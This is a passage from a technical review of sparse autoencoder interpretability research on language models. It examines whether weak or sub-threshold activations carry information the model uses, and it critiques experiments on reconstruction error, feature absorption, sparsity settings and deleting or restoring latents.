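| 100 | 0.50 | 1% | 26% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

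In the last row, two texts that share the cue but reason differently have activations about 7.1 apart, which is as far as each is from zero. JumpReLU reconstructs both as $5\,v_1$, so nothing that distinguished them remains. The argument that false scores add no information doesn't apply here either, because $g$ is independent of $a$ and cannot be inferred from the latents the SAE kept.

Much depends on the assumption that $g$ is equally likely to point in any direction. If the 1,000 small components always came in the same proportions, they would form a single direction of strength 5, and training would probably give it its own latent. Variation has to favour no direction for every possible dictionary of this size to miss it. But such variation is also harder for the language model to use. A neuron that reads one fixed direction receives a typical signal of 0.16, just as a latent does, so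 a later layer would need many neurons, or very large weights, to make much use of it. Real activations probably vary less evenly, with some directions strong enough to get their own latents and a long tail of weaker ones.

Ma and colleagues' experiments concern the cue rather than the spread part. They used Gemma 3 Instruct models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In each of 14 main configurations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each latent, they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate it into web text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the latents responded to the words alone.

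Gemini 3 Pro tested 248 of the remaining latents by writing texts that activated each latent but contained no reasoning, and by paraphrasing real reasoning until the latent's activation fell below 5 percent of its highest value. None of the 248 reliably tracked reasoning. Smaller runs on three other models gave similar results.

So latents that seem to detect reasoning mostly detect cues, as the two-part model predicts. But all these tests use activations that the SAE kept, so they can't show that a signal is spread across activations below the threshold. The same results would follow if the language model represented reasoning through several strong latents together, in some nonlinear form, or not at all in the layers tested. Ma and colleagues leave the first two possibilities open and say their evidence doesn't rule out an SAE representing reasoning in some other way.

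### Latents that switch off when an adjective is added

*Beyond a Bag of Features* comes closer to the question because it examines the scores of latents that have become inactive. It compares a bare noun in a short sentence ("This is a shovel") with the same noun after one to five adjectives ("This is a yellow shovel"), using 200 such sequences and measuring the SAE's latents only at the noun's tokens. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the noun's latents to stay active while others also become active. SAEs trained on artificial activations with known features mostly behave this way if they have enough latents.

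In SAEs trained on real language models, typically 20 to 60 percent of the latents active on a bare noun are inactive once the noun has adjectives. The study covers five Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The rate rises with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. For a single adjective, it levels off at around 50 percent in the deeper layers. Some loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE, since any newly active latent has to replace an old one, but SAEs without a fixed number of active latents lose similar proportions.

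The first adjective usually causes the largest loss, possibly because it changes the word before the noun from an article to an adjective. A latent that detects a noun directly after an article should then switch off. A rate of 50 percent therefore doesn't mean that half of the information about shovels has disappeared.

The study applied the same SAE to the residual stream at every preceding layer to check whether the lost latents had been active earlier. In Gemma 3 270M, with an SAE of about 16,000 latents, roughly 60 percent of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active at some earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower for latents lost in the early and late layers.

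The study then sorted the pre-activations of lost latents into two groups. Those between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, where $\theta$ is the latent's threshold, count as near-zero, and those below $-\theta$ count as negative. A negative pre-activation would suggest that something in the activation points against the latent, while a near-zero one suggests only that the latent's direction has faded.

About 80 percent of the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer fell into the near-zero group. This figure comes from the Gemma 3 270M SAE with one adjective added, and describes the noun tokens at the layer where the loss occurs. In the middle layers, previously active latents are about 60 percent of all lost latents, so those in the near-zero group make up roughly half of the total ($0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$). Most of the larger Gemma models show a similar pattern.

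For lost latents that had never been active earlier, the study used a stricter test, which required the score to stay in one group through all the layers up to the loss. Few latents passed, at least when the test covered the whole phrase. More had scores that stayed near zero on the noun alone, especially in the middle layers of several models.

The 80 percent doesn't establish that the noun's latents are still faintly active under the threshold. The near-zero band includes slightly negative scores, which are not sub-threshold activity. A lost latent in a JumpReLU SAE must also score below $\theta$, or it would still be active, so the result shows only that few scores fall below $-\theta$. Entirely absent features could give the same result. In the earlier interference example, with the threshold at 3.2, about 95 percent of absent features would score in the band. The 80 percent would indicate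 faint activity only if the lost latents scored higher within the band than latents unrelated to the noun.

The other models are harder to compare because their SAEs follow different rules. For these models, the study sets $\theta$ to 0.1, which it describes as a pragmatic choice. Llama's results resemble Gemma's. In Mistral, almost all the lost latents that had been active earlier are negative, but its SAE uses a plain ReLU and has no sub-threshold activity, so its near-zero group can contain only scores between $-0.1$ and 0. GPT-2 small shows no clear pattern. Its TopK SAE can drop latents that score well above 0.1, which belong to neither group.

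Interference and feature absorption explain only part of the losses. Random combinations of latent directions produce enough interference to match the observed loss rate at some layers, but their loss rate doesn't rise with depth as it does on real text. If absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, were the main cause, the Gemma SAEs should lose fewer latents than the others because their training method is meant to reduce it, but they lose about as many.

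The results show that an SAE's active latents poorly reflect what an earlier layer represented about the noun. It is still unclear whether the missing information is still present as weak activity or whether the language model has replaced it with a different representation of "yellow shovel".

### Small activations with large effects

Whether a faint trace of the noun matters depends on how sensitive the model is to its direction. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, perturbed GPT-2's activations in random directions and found only a weak correlation between the size of a perturbation and the change in the model's loss. The effect could vary a thousandfold depending on the direction.

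They then changed how a TopK SAE chooses its latents. Instead of ranking latents by pre-activation $\pi_i$ alone, their version ranks them by

$$\pi_i\,\bigl(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}|\bigr),$$

where $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the language model's cross-entropy loss at the activation and $\beta$ is a large constant. A weak latent can now displace a stronger one if the loss is more sensitive to its direction. At the same number of active latents, the new SAE did slightly less damage to the model's predictions than ordinary TopK, with about the same reconstruction error.

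One might expect a bigger improvement if ordinary SAEs routinely discarded weak but important latents. Even the small gain is hard to attribute to weak latents, because the new rule also changes which latents the SAE learns, and the gradient depends on the true next token, which an ordinary SAE is not given.

A more direct comparison comes from Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, who left the SAE as it was and measured the influence of each latent. They define influence as the change in the model's score for its answer when the latent's activation $z_i$ goes to zero. To avoid running the model once per latent, they approximate it by

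$$\text{influence}_i \approx \frac{\partial p}{\partial z_i}\, z_i,$$

where $p$ is the score. Size is only one of the two factors. A latent at 0.5 with a sensitivity of 10 has more influence than one at 4 with a sensitivity of 1.

Shu and colleagues tested the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 Instruct model, with an SAE of 131,000 latents at layer 9, on questions about short passages that the model had answered correctly. They ranked the latents by average activation over the prompt, and separately by average influence, then deleted latents from the top or bottom of each ranking. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed exactly right.

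| Latents deleted | Largest activation | Largest influence | Smallest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8 | 80.5 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 51.2 | 98.5 |
| 30 | 75.4 | 37.8 | 98.5 |
| about 51 | 53.4 | 30.6 | 98.4 |

Deleting the ten most influential latents did more damage than deleting the 51 or so most active ones. Only 18 percent of the top 51 latents by activation were also in the top 51 by influence. The gap was wider at layers 20 and 31, where deleting the top half by influence left 9 and 7 percent of answers right, while deleting the top half by activation left 74 and 70 percent right. The same pattern was weaker in an SAE for Llama 3 8B.

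Large activations therefore predict influence poorly, but this does not show that small activations matter. The ranking averages each latent's activation over the whole prompt, so a latent that fires strongly on one token out of 150 and is silent on the rest has a low average. Some of the influential latents that the ranking missed may be of this kind, such as a latent that marks the answer in the passage and fires only there.

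The last column of the table also counts against the view that weak activations carry information, since deleting the 51 least active latents left more than 98 percent of the answers unchanged. Every latent in the experiment had already passed the SAE's threshold, so the results show that a weakly active latent can be important, but not that anything below the threshold is.

### Information present and information used

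Information is present in an activation if someone can recover it from the activation. The model uses that information if changing it would change what the model does. In the worked example, a simple linear readout could recover all 1,000 spread strengths exactly because the directions are orthonormal. This would work even if no later layer used any of them. A neuron with input weights $w$ responds to a component $c$ only through the product $w \cdot c$. If that product is zero for every later neuron and attention head, the component has no effect, however much information it encodes.

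Language models may well carry a good deal of information they don't use. One layer might write the spelling of a word into the residual stream for the next layer to read. The spelling stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An SAE placed much later would detect it as weak activity, even though the model no longer uses it. The lost latents that had been active at earlier layers could be leftovers of this kind. *Beyond a Bag of Features* interprets their earlier activity as a sign that the model still uses many of them, but the test shows only that the SAE could detect them at those earlier layers. The earlier finding that SAEs with more active latents are better at predicting known properties of text, such as sentiment, is also evidence only that the information is present.

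The evidence that the model uses weak activity comes from latents that the SAE kept. To find out whether the model also uses the activity that the SAE discarded, an experimenter has to change that activity and see whether the model's predictions change. Testing one latent at a time would not be enough, because each latent has little effect when a signal is spread across many. Suppose that deleting each of 1,000 weak latents lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.001, and that these effects add up. A ranking by influence would place them all near the bottom. Deleting 51 would reduce the answer's probability by about 5 percent, which would rarely change the model's choice. Deleting all 1,000 would reduce it to just over a third of its original value.

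## The case that the autoencoder's substitution does the damage

Replacing the original activation $x$ with an SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ changes the discarded activity and makes the language model's predictions worse. On the substitution view, most of this harm comes from the SAE's own errors, so it is poor evidence that the model needed the discarded activity.

If the autoencoder's substitution does the damage, a reconstruction should harm the model more than its distance from the original would suggest. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, found this in GPT-2 small, although later work changed what the result seems to mean.

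### Reconstructions against random vectors

Gurnee used a public set of L1-trained SAEs, each with about 24,600 latents, on the residual stream. For each of 2 million tokens, he measured the distance between the activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and drew a random vector at the same distance from $x$. He then substituted each vector for $x$ and compared the model's predictions with the original ones. Depending on the layer, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times higher for the reconstruction than for the random vector. The rise in cross-entropy loss was two to four times higher, so the predictions got worse as well as different. The whole distribution of KL values shifted upward, so the gap was not due to a handful of extreme tokens.

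For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there, because an attention output is only one layer's contribution to the residual stream.

Reconstructions are usually shorter than the original activations, so Gurnee also tested whether length caused the gap. Shortening the original activation to the length of its reconstruction, without changing its direction, produced almost no KL divergence. Lengthening the reconstruction to match the original slightly increased the divergence. He concluded that the reconstruction's direction, not its shrinkage, causes the gap.

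The first conclusion is sound, but the second goes too far, because shrinkage also changes the vector's direction. Suppose two latents with perpendicular directions have strengths of 10 and 1.2, and an L1 penalty lowers them to 9 and 0.2. Rescaling the vector to its original length raises the weaker latent only to 0.22. Neither length test would detect this loss.

Another possible explanation was that errors accumulate across tokens. An SAE might make a similar mistake on every token of a text, and attention could add these mistakes together, whereas independent random errors would partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation only at position 32, in 16,000 texts, and followed the predictions over the next 16 tokens. All the divergences were smaller, but the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as the random vector at position 32 and at the next token,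 except at layer 11, where this held only at position 32.

Finally, Gurnee looked at single tokens. For a token at position 48, he drew 500 random vectors that were as far from the layer 6 activation as the reconstruction was, and compared their KL values with the reconstruction's. He then repeated this for several other tokens. Many reconstructions had about the same KL as an average random vector, and many others had a far higher one. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers, but rare tokens were no worse than common ones, and he found no obvious pattern in which tokens were difficult.

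In a comment on Gurnee's post, Riggs reported a partial replication on the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. At one of these sites, random perturbations had a very large effect. He suggested that SAEs might do better than random noise when the error is large and worse when it is small, in which case no single ratio would describe an SAE.

### Why random noise is a weak baseline

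Gurnee first hypothesized that random noise might be the wrong comparison. If half of the dimensions of a model's activations had no effect on its output, half of a random perturbation's squared length would fall in those dimensions and have no effect either.

The size of this effect follows from a standard approximation. Let $e$ be a small perturbation of the activation. It changes the model's logits, the raw scores that become next-token probabilities, by roughly $Je$, where $J$ is a matrix of derivatives. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the changes matter. To second order, the KL divergence is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its original probability $p$:

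$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}_p(Je) = \tfrac12\, e^\top F e, \qquad F = J^\top\bigl(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\bigr)J.$$

The matrix $F$ gives the model's sensitivity in every direction. Suppose that 50 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small matter equally and the rest don't matter. On average, $50/768$, or 6.5 percent, of the squared length of random noise falls in the 50 that matter. An error of the same length with 20 percent of its squared length there does about three times as much harm, which is within Gurnee's range of 2.2 to 4.5. Shares of 14 to 29 percent would reproduce the whole range.

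An SAE's error could easily have 20 percent of its variance in the sensitive dimensions without anything being wrong with the SAE. If real activations also have 20 percent of their variance there, an SAE that lost a little of everything would make errors with the same share. If real activations have 40 percent there, the SAE's error is only half as harmful as we would expect an error shaped like the data to be. Whether the error looks bad therefore depends on the baseline.

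The approximation holds only for small perturbations, and a model's response to larger ones can be flat at first and then steep, as the activation plateaus suggest. KL divergence itself also produces some of this shape. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani and colleagues saw a step-like KL curve even when they perturbed the activation just before the final conversion to logits, where no later layer could correct an error. One reason may be that, under the formula, doubling a perturbation quadruples its KL divergence. They therefore mainly measured how far the final layer's activations moved.

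A high KL divergence doesn't always mean harm, either. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions lowered the model's next-token loss, although with 64 active latents their KL divergence was about 4.5 times that of a TopK SAE. The paper attributes this to the reconstructions shifting probability towards the correct token. Gurnee also measured the loss, so his result doesn't have this problem.

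### Baselines built from real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel had already moved away from uniform random noise in July 2024, having found that GPT-2 is much less sensitive to it than to noise shaped like real activations. They did not test SAE errors, however, and their perturbations had a flaw of their own. They moved the activation $x$ towards a target $x'$, which gives

$$x + t\,(x' - x) = (1-t)\,x + t\,x'.$$

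At $t = 0.2$, the perturbation adds a fifth of the target but also weakens every feature already present on the token by a fifth.

Lee and Heimersheim removed this second effect by taking the direction from two other activations, $x_1 - x_2$, neither of which is the original. They call this a mixture, and they made one version from real activations and another from random vectors with matching mean and covariance. At layer 6, perturbing towards a target changed the predictions more than a mixture perturbation of the same length. Mixtures of real activations had barely more effect than mixtures of random vectors, so the earlier finding that real directions are special was probably due in large part to the weakening of the original activation.

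They then repeated Gurnee's comparison. Reconstructions still did much more damage than uniform noise at the same distance, but on average the mixtures did about as much damage as the reconstructions. At layer 6, this held for SAEs from two sources and at several sparsity levels. At other layers of GPT-2 small, the reconstruction sometimes did more damage than the random mixture and sometimes less, according to Lee's blog version (2024). It is unclear from the post whether the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves cause this variation.

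Engels and colleagues cite both replies for the claim that the gap disappears when the baseline is the difference between two random activations, but the claim is stronger than the evidence in either. Heimersheim and Mendel's experiment did not involve SAE errors, and Lee and Heimersheim found that the gap closes on average but remains at individual layers, in one direction or the other. Their result does rule out using Gurnee's ratios as evidence that SAEs make unusually destructive errors.

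Even if SAE errors did exactly as much damage as the mixture baseline, that would not show that they are harmless. A mixture spreads its squared length over directions in proportion to how much real activations vary along them. Training on squared error pushes an SAE to capture the directions with the most variance first, so its remaining errors should lie more in the other directions. If the model is most sensitive where its activations vary most, these errors should do less damage than a mixture of the same length. Equal damage would suggest either that the model's sensitivity doesn't follow this pattern or that SAEs miss a disproportionate amount of what the model uses.

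Another difference is that the baseline mixture mostly adds features unrelated to the token or subtracts features that were already absent, while an SAE error removes features that are present. Lindsey found in earlier experiments that removing an active latent affects a model much more than doubling it. A baseline that removed a random part of each token's own content would be a closer comparison.

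Lee and Heimersheim also stretched and shrank the errors, keeping their directions fixed. For ordinary SAEs, errors of the same length changed the predictions more when they came from sparser SAEs. Sparser SAEs therefore make errors that are both larger and in directions to which the model is more sensitive, perhaps because these SAEs have to drop more important features.

The results were different for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of only the activation. Their reconstructions lie far from the original activations but cause little KL divergence. Along their error directions, the divergence stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. Two unrelated activations at this layer are on average about 82 apart, so a reconstruction can be more than half that distance from the original and still barely change the predictions.

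This partly fits the substitution view, because it shows that a large reconstruction error need not do much damage if it points in a harmless direction. But the low divergence may not mean that the reconstruction preserved the model's normal computation. Lee suggests that end-to-end SAEs may achieve low divergence by using parts of activation space outside the usual range.

Lee and Heimersheim tested the effect of added content more directly by moving activations along the directions of latents that were inactive on the text. For every SAE, this changed the predictions more than uniform noise of the same length did. A latent that fires by mistake can therefore do considerable damage for its size, but the test doesn't show how often this happens or how strongly the latents fire when it does.

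Giglemiani and colleagues tested what happens when the wrong latents fire together. They perturbed real activations entering the second layer of GPT-2 small towards synthetic vectors made from SAE latents. The table shows the average perturbation length at which the final layer's activations changed fastest.

| Target of the perturbation | Length |
|---|---|
| A real activation | 20.6 |
| Active latents replaced by others with similar firing rates and similar angles to the strongest latent | 21.7 |
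| Active latents replaced by others with similar firing rates | 24.8 |
| A random vector with real mean and covariance | 26.2 |

The model therefore responds to how latents combine, and an arbitrary collection of them is not equivalent to a real activation. But an ordinary reconstruction keeps the combination that the encoder found. In a separate check, Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that reconstruction error contributed very little to the difference between synthetic and real activations, which counts against the idea that a reconstruction is a deeply unnatural input. This evidence is limited because it comes from one early layer and the last token of ten-token texts, and because all the perturbations in the table also weaken the original activation.

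Gurnee recommended that SAE evaluations report the effect of the reconstruction alongside that of a random vector equally far from the original activation. The benchmark suite SAEBench instead compares the reconstruction with a vector of zeros. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines the suite's KL score as one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's KL divergence to the zero vector's. This score depends on both the size of an error and how much harm the error does for its size, so it can't show whether an SAE's errors point in harmful directions.

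### Separating missing content from added content

None of these baselines shows whether an error does harm because something is missing or because something extra is there. Write the change made by the swap as $\hat{x} - x = a - m$, where $m$ is the content that the reconstruction lacks and $a$ is the content that the SAE added. The approximation for the KL divergence then has three parts:

$$\tfrac12 (a-m)^\top F (a-m) = \tfrac12\, m^\top F m + \tfrac12\, a^\top F a - m^\top F a.$$

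The first part is the effect of deleting the missing content alone, the second is the effect of the addition alone, and the third is their interaction. In the two-feature example at the start, the lost feature contributed $m = (0.3, 0.4)$ and the excess in the other latent contributed $a = (0.3, 0)$. If the model is sensitive only to the first coordinate, with a sensitivity of 1, each change alone produces a KL divergence of 0.045, but together they cancel and the swap has no effect. If the model is instead sensitive only to the second coordinate, the whole effect of 0.08 comes from the missing feature.

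Whether or not a swap does harm, the model may therefore have needed the information that was lost. Gurnee recognised that this could be true of a harmful swap. Another of his hypotheses was that SAEs leave out features that are active together in large numbers. GPT-2 small's position embeddings, for example, span about 20 dimensions, so an SAE would need around 20 active latents just to represent where a token is in the text. A mention of Central Park might activate features for the park, the city, the state and the country at once. If a sparse code drops some features that the model needs, the reconstruction will be worse than random noise because content is missing, even if the SAE has added nothing harmful.

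Evidence for the substitution view has to come from cases where researchers can identify the content that the autoencoder added. These cases also show that content is not always lost when a latent is set to zero.

### Absorption

Some features imply others. The word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for the word never appears without the feature for its first letter. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues show that SAEs use such relationships to activate fewer latents. The latent for "short" includes the direction for "starts with S", and the general "starts with S" latent does not activate on that word.

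A toy calculation shows why training favours this. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the general and the specific feature, each with strength 1 when active. Representing both separately takes two latents with a total strength of 2. A single latent with direction $(f_0 + f_1)/\sqrt{2}$ represents the same vector exactly at strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. This reduces an L1 penalty by $0.59\lambda$ and a penalty on the number of active latents by $\lambda$. The general latent must then stay off when the specific feature is present. An encoder row of $f_0 - f_1$ achieves this, because it gives a score of 1 when only the general feature is active and 0 when both are.

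To check this, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed version of that pair and recovered the other two.

They also traced a case in Gemma 2 2B, using a layer 3 SAE from Gemma Scope with an average of 59 active latents per token. A general latent detects words that start with S fairly well, but doesn't fire on "short", which the model can spell. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. This latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a linear classifier uses for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction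 to the reconstruction.

To check that the model uses this component, they asked it for the word's first letter and deleted latents one at a time. Deleting the "short" latent lowered the correct letter's score far more than deleting any other. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, deleting the rest of it had no significant effect.

The SAE still writes the word's first letter when the general latent is zero, though a researcher who saw only that zero might conclude that the SAE had thrown the letter away. Switching the latent back on would write the letter a second time, and any resulting damage would come from this attempted repair. In the toy case, lowering the threshold would not reveal anything, since the general latent's score is exactly zero.

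Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE is unlikely to eliminate it. Their tests all concern first letters, where the correct answer is easy to establish. The effect of absorption on less clear-cut features is harder to measure.

### When L0 is too low

The sparsity setting can also distort the whole dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial activations with five perpendicular features, each active 40 percent of the time, so two were active on average. With L0, the average number of active latents, set to 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. One feature tended to occur with each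 of the other four, and the latents for those four all picked up part of its direction. When they made that feature tend not to occur with the others, the four latents picked up part of its direction with a negative sign.

The incentive is visible in an even simpler case. Suppose an SAE may use only one latent on tokens where feature B is active, and that feature A is also active on a share $q$ of them. Both have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. If the latent writes only B, the average squared error is $q$, because A is missing on that share of tokens. If it also writes an amount $c$ of A every time, the error becomes

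$$q\,(1-c)^2 + (1-q)\,c^2,$$

which is lowest at $c = q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$. With $q = 0.8$, the error falls from 0.8 to 0.16. The price is that the SAE writes A at strength 0.8 on the fifth of these tokens where it is absent. A negative amount can arise in the same way. If the decoder bias already supplies the average amount of A, and A is less common than usual when B is active, the best latent for B subtracts some of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest, as an illustration, that a latent for French poetry might acquire a negative component for Harry Potter.

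Here the reconstruction contains added content that the SAE learned because it was allowed too few active latents. This content can even improve the SAE's mean squared error, the usual measure of reconstruction quality. In a larger artificial dataset with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that good reconstruction is poor evidence of a correct dictionary. On its artificial data, three of four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

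Neither result shows that the mixed directions cause damage in a language model, where a small squared error may still be worth a few false additions. But there is some evidence that the mixing occurs in such models. Latents that contain parts of many features should overlap with almost any activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the dot products between activations and all the decoder directions. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the products were widely spread around zero for SAEs with an L0 of 10 or 2,000, and much more tightly clustered at 200. At 750, most were even closer to zero, but a second group had high values. This may mean that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

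In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point were also the best at detecting known properties of text from a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. The evidence for the general pattern is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 200. For one Gemma layer, the overlap measure stayed nearly flat over a long range above that point, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the measure an imperfect guide. Less sparse SAEs could also detect properties better partly because they keep more information, although that would not explain why detection gets worse again at higher L0.

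The amount of weak activity therefore depends partly on the SAE. If a latent's encoder row mixes features in the way its decoder direction does, the latent will receive a weak positive score whenever any of those features is active. A researcher who counted weak scores in a very sparse SAE would include some that a better dictionary would not produce.

An experimenter can avoid comparing two different dictionaries by keeping one SAE and changing only which of its scores pass the threshold. But if that SAE's dictionary is already mixed, restoring a weak latent for B also adds some of A, even where another latent has already added it. Restoring the latent might then not help the model, even if the model depends on B.

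## What happens when weak activations are deleted or restored

The easiest way to delete weak activations is to raise the activation threshold after training and see how much worse the language model performs. Logan Smith did this in 2024 with L1-trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 3 of Pythia-70M-deduped, a version of Pythia-70M trained on text without duplicates.

### Deleting the lowest activations

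Smith had noticed that strong activations usually made sense and weak ones did not. If 20 latents were active on a token, he could interpret roughly the top five. One latent fired most strongly on apostrophes, less strongly on similar tokens, and most weakly on a huge number of unrelated tokens.

He compared four ways of deleting the lowest activations, including a separate cutoff for each latent, since some latents fire ten times as strongly as others on average. Zeroing every activation below a single cutoff for all latents, such as 0.1, worked best. It halved L0 and raised the cross-entropy loss by about 0.08, equivalent to giving the true next token about 8 percent less probability.

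Smith reasoned that if the weak activations only modelled noise, deleting them would raise the reconstruction error without changing the language model's loss. Deleting them raised both, so he concluded that the weak activations mattered for predictions as well as for reconstruction.

Only the rise in the language model's loss is evidence that the weak activations matter to the model. SAE training penalizes every activation, so one that didn't reduce the reconstruction error would be unlikely to remain after training. Deleting those that remained was therefore almost certain to raise the reconstruction error, whatever they represented.

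The rise in loss could also have a cause other than lost information. Activations are never negative, so deleting the weak ones removes their average contribution as well as the part that varies from token to token. The decoder bias had adapted to that average during training. Smith also didn't test a control perturbation of the same size, so we can't tell whether a rise of 0.08 is large for a perturbation of that size.

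In another respect, the test probably understates what weak features do. In the earlier soft-threshold example, shrinkage would reduce a strength of 1.05 to an activation of 0.05, so deleting that activation would remove only the remaining 0.05. A low activation in an L1 SAE therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is weak.

Smith at first described the global cutoff as equivalent to adding a constant to the encoder bias. A commenter pointed out that a bias shift would also have shrunk every activation that survived.

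Another commenter asked why the loss was above 5 everywhere, when a one-layer model scored 4.3. This was partly because Smith had evaluated the SAEs on different text from their training data. The pattern held when he repeated the test on the training data, except among the sparsest SAEs. But he tested only one layer of one very small model, and every activation he deleted had already passed the encoder.

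Gao and colleagues report that training a ReLU SAE with a low L1 penalty and then removing its weakest activations sometimes works better than training with a higher penalty to reach the same sparsity. This fits Smith's finding that deleting the weakest activations does fairly little harm, though it could also be because a higher penalty shrinks the strong activations.

Deleting weak activations has little effect on average, but a controlled test shows that some deletions do more harm. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) deleted latents tied to a single token in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. It compared each one with five randomly chosen latents of other kinds that had similar activations at the same positions. Deleting the single-token latents lowered the relevant token's score more than deleting the comparison latents did, even among the quarter with the weakest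 activations.

However, the difference was smaller for the weakest quarter of activations. On a scale where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means that the single-token latent always does more damage, the weakest quarter scored between 0.27 and 0.43, and the strongest between 0.69 and 0.83. The comparison also favours the single-token latents because it measures the score of a token that the random latents may have no connection to. Still, it shows that two equally weak activations can have very different effects. These activations, too, had all passed the SAE's threshold.

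### Restoring a raw score

To test what the threshold removed, one has to put it back, and this raises the question of how much to put back. In the two-feature example, the SAE zeroed the second latent and left an error of $(0, 0.4)$. The latent's raw score was 2.30, mostly because of interference. Adding it back at that strength changes the error to

$$(0,\ 0.4) - 2.30\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (-1.38,\ -1.44),$$

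whose norm is 1.99, five times the original 0.4. Restoring a feature that really was present has made the reconstruction much worse.

In general, adding a unit direction $d$ at strength $c$ to a reconstruction with error $e$ changes the squared error by

$$c^2 - 2c\,(d \cdot e).$$

The best strength is $c = d \cdot e$, and any strength above twice that makes the error larger than leaving the latent out. Here $d_2 \cdot e = 0.32$, so restoring the latent at 0.32 lowers the error's norm to 0.24. The remaining error comes from the first latent, which is still 0.3 too strong. Refitting both strengths together gives 3 and 0.5 and removes the error.

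| Treatment of the second latent | First strength | Second strength | Error norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at zero | 3.3 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Restore the raw score | 3.3 | 2.30 | 1.99 |
| Project the error onto $d_2$ | 3.3 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Refit both strengths | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0 |

All the rows use the same two directions, so restoring raw scores tests the encoder as much as the discarded content. A bad result might only mean that the encoder scored the latent badly.

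The problem grows with the number of latents. Take the earlier interference example, with 60 features at strength 10 and about 8,200 other latents that score above zero although their features are absent. Each score is $s = d \cdot x$, so adding $s\,d$ back contributes $s^2/\|x\|$ along the activation's own direction. The mean of $s^2$ is 2.6 and the length of $x$ is about 77, which makes the total along $x$

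$$\frac{8{,}200 \times 2.6}{77} \approx 275,$$

or about 3.5 times the activation itself. The parts perpendicular to $x$ add up to a roughly random vector of length 146. If the SAE had recovered the 60 features perfectly, restoring the other scores would turn a perfect reconstruction into one with an error four times as long as the activation. A trained encoder would do better than this, but the calculation shows how badly raw restoration can fail even when the threshold discarded nothing of value.

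Refitting avoids the problem, but it also corrects latents that the SAE never zeroed. Gao and colleagues ran an encoder, kept its choice of active latents, and optimised only the strengths of those latents to minimise squared error. This improved both the reconstruction and the language model's loss. In ReLU SAEs the strengths tended to rise, as expected if refitting was undoing shrinkage. In TopK SAEs the changes were smaller and showed no bias in either direction.

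*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports that such a refit cut a TopK SAE's squared error by 64.8 percent on artificial data, while the mean strength of the active latents hardly changed. An experiment that refits kept and restored latents together must therefore use a refit of the kept latents alone as its baseline. Otherwise, the benefit of correcting the kept latents would be attributed to the restored ones.

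Another option is to score each latent against the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, build an SAE that does this using matching pursuit, a classical algorithm. The encoder picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. In the example, the second latent would score 0.32 instead of 2.30.

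No step can increase the reconstruction error. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out that one can therefore keep improving the reconstruction by adding steps after training, which other SAEs do not guarantee. Costa and colleagues demonstrate the method mainly on images of handwritten digits. It offers a better way to restore weak activity, but the guarantee applies to the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, not to how a language model behaves when given the reconstruction.

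### Reading out more latents than in training

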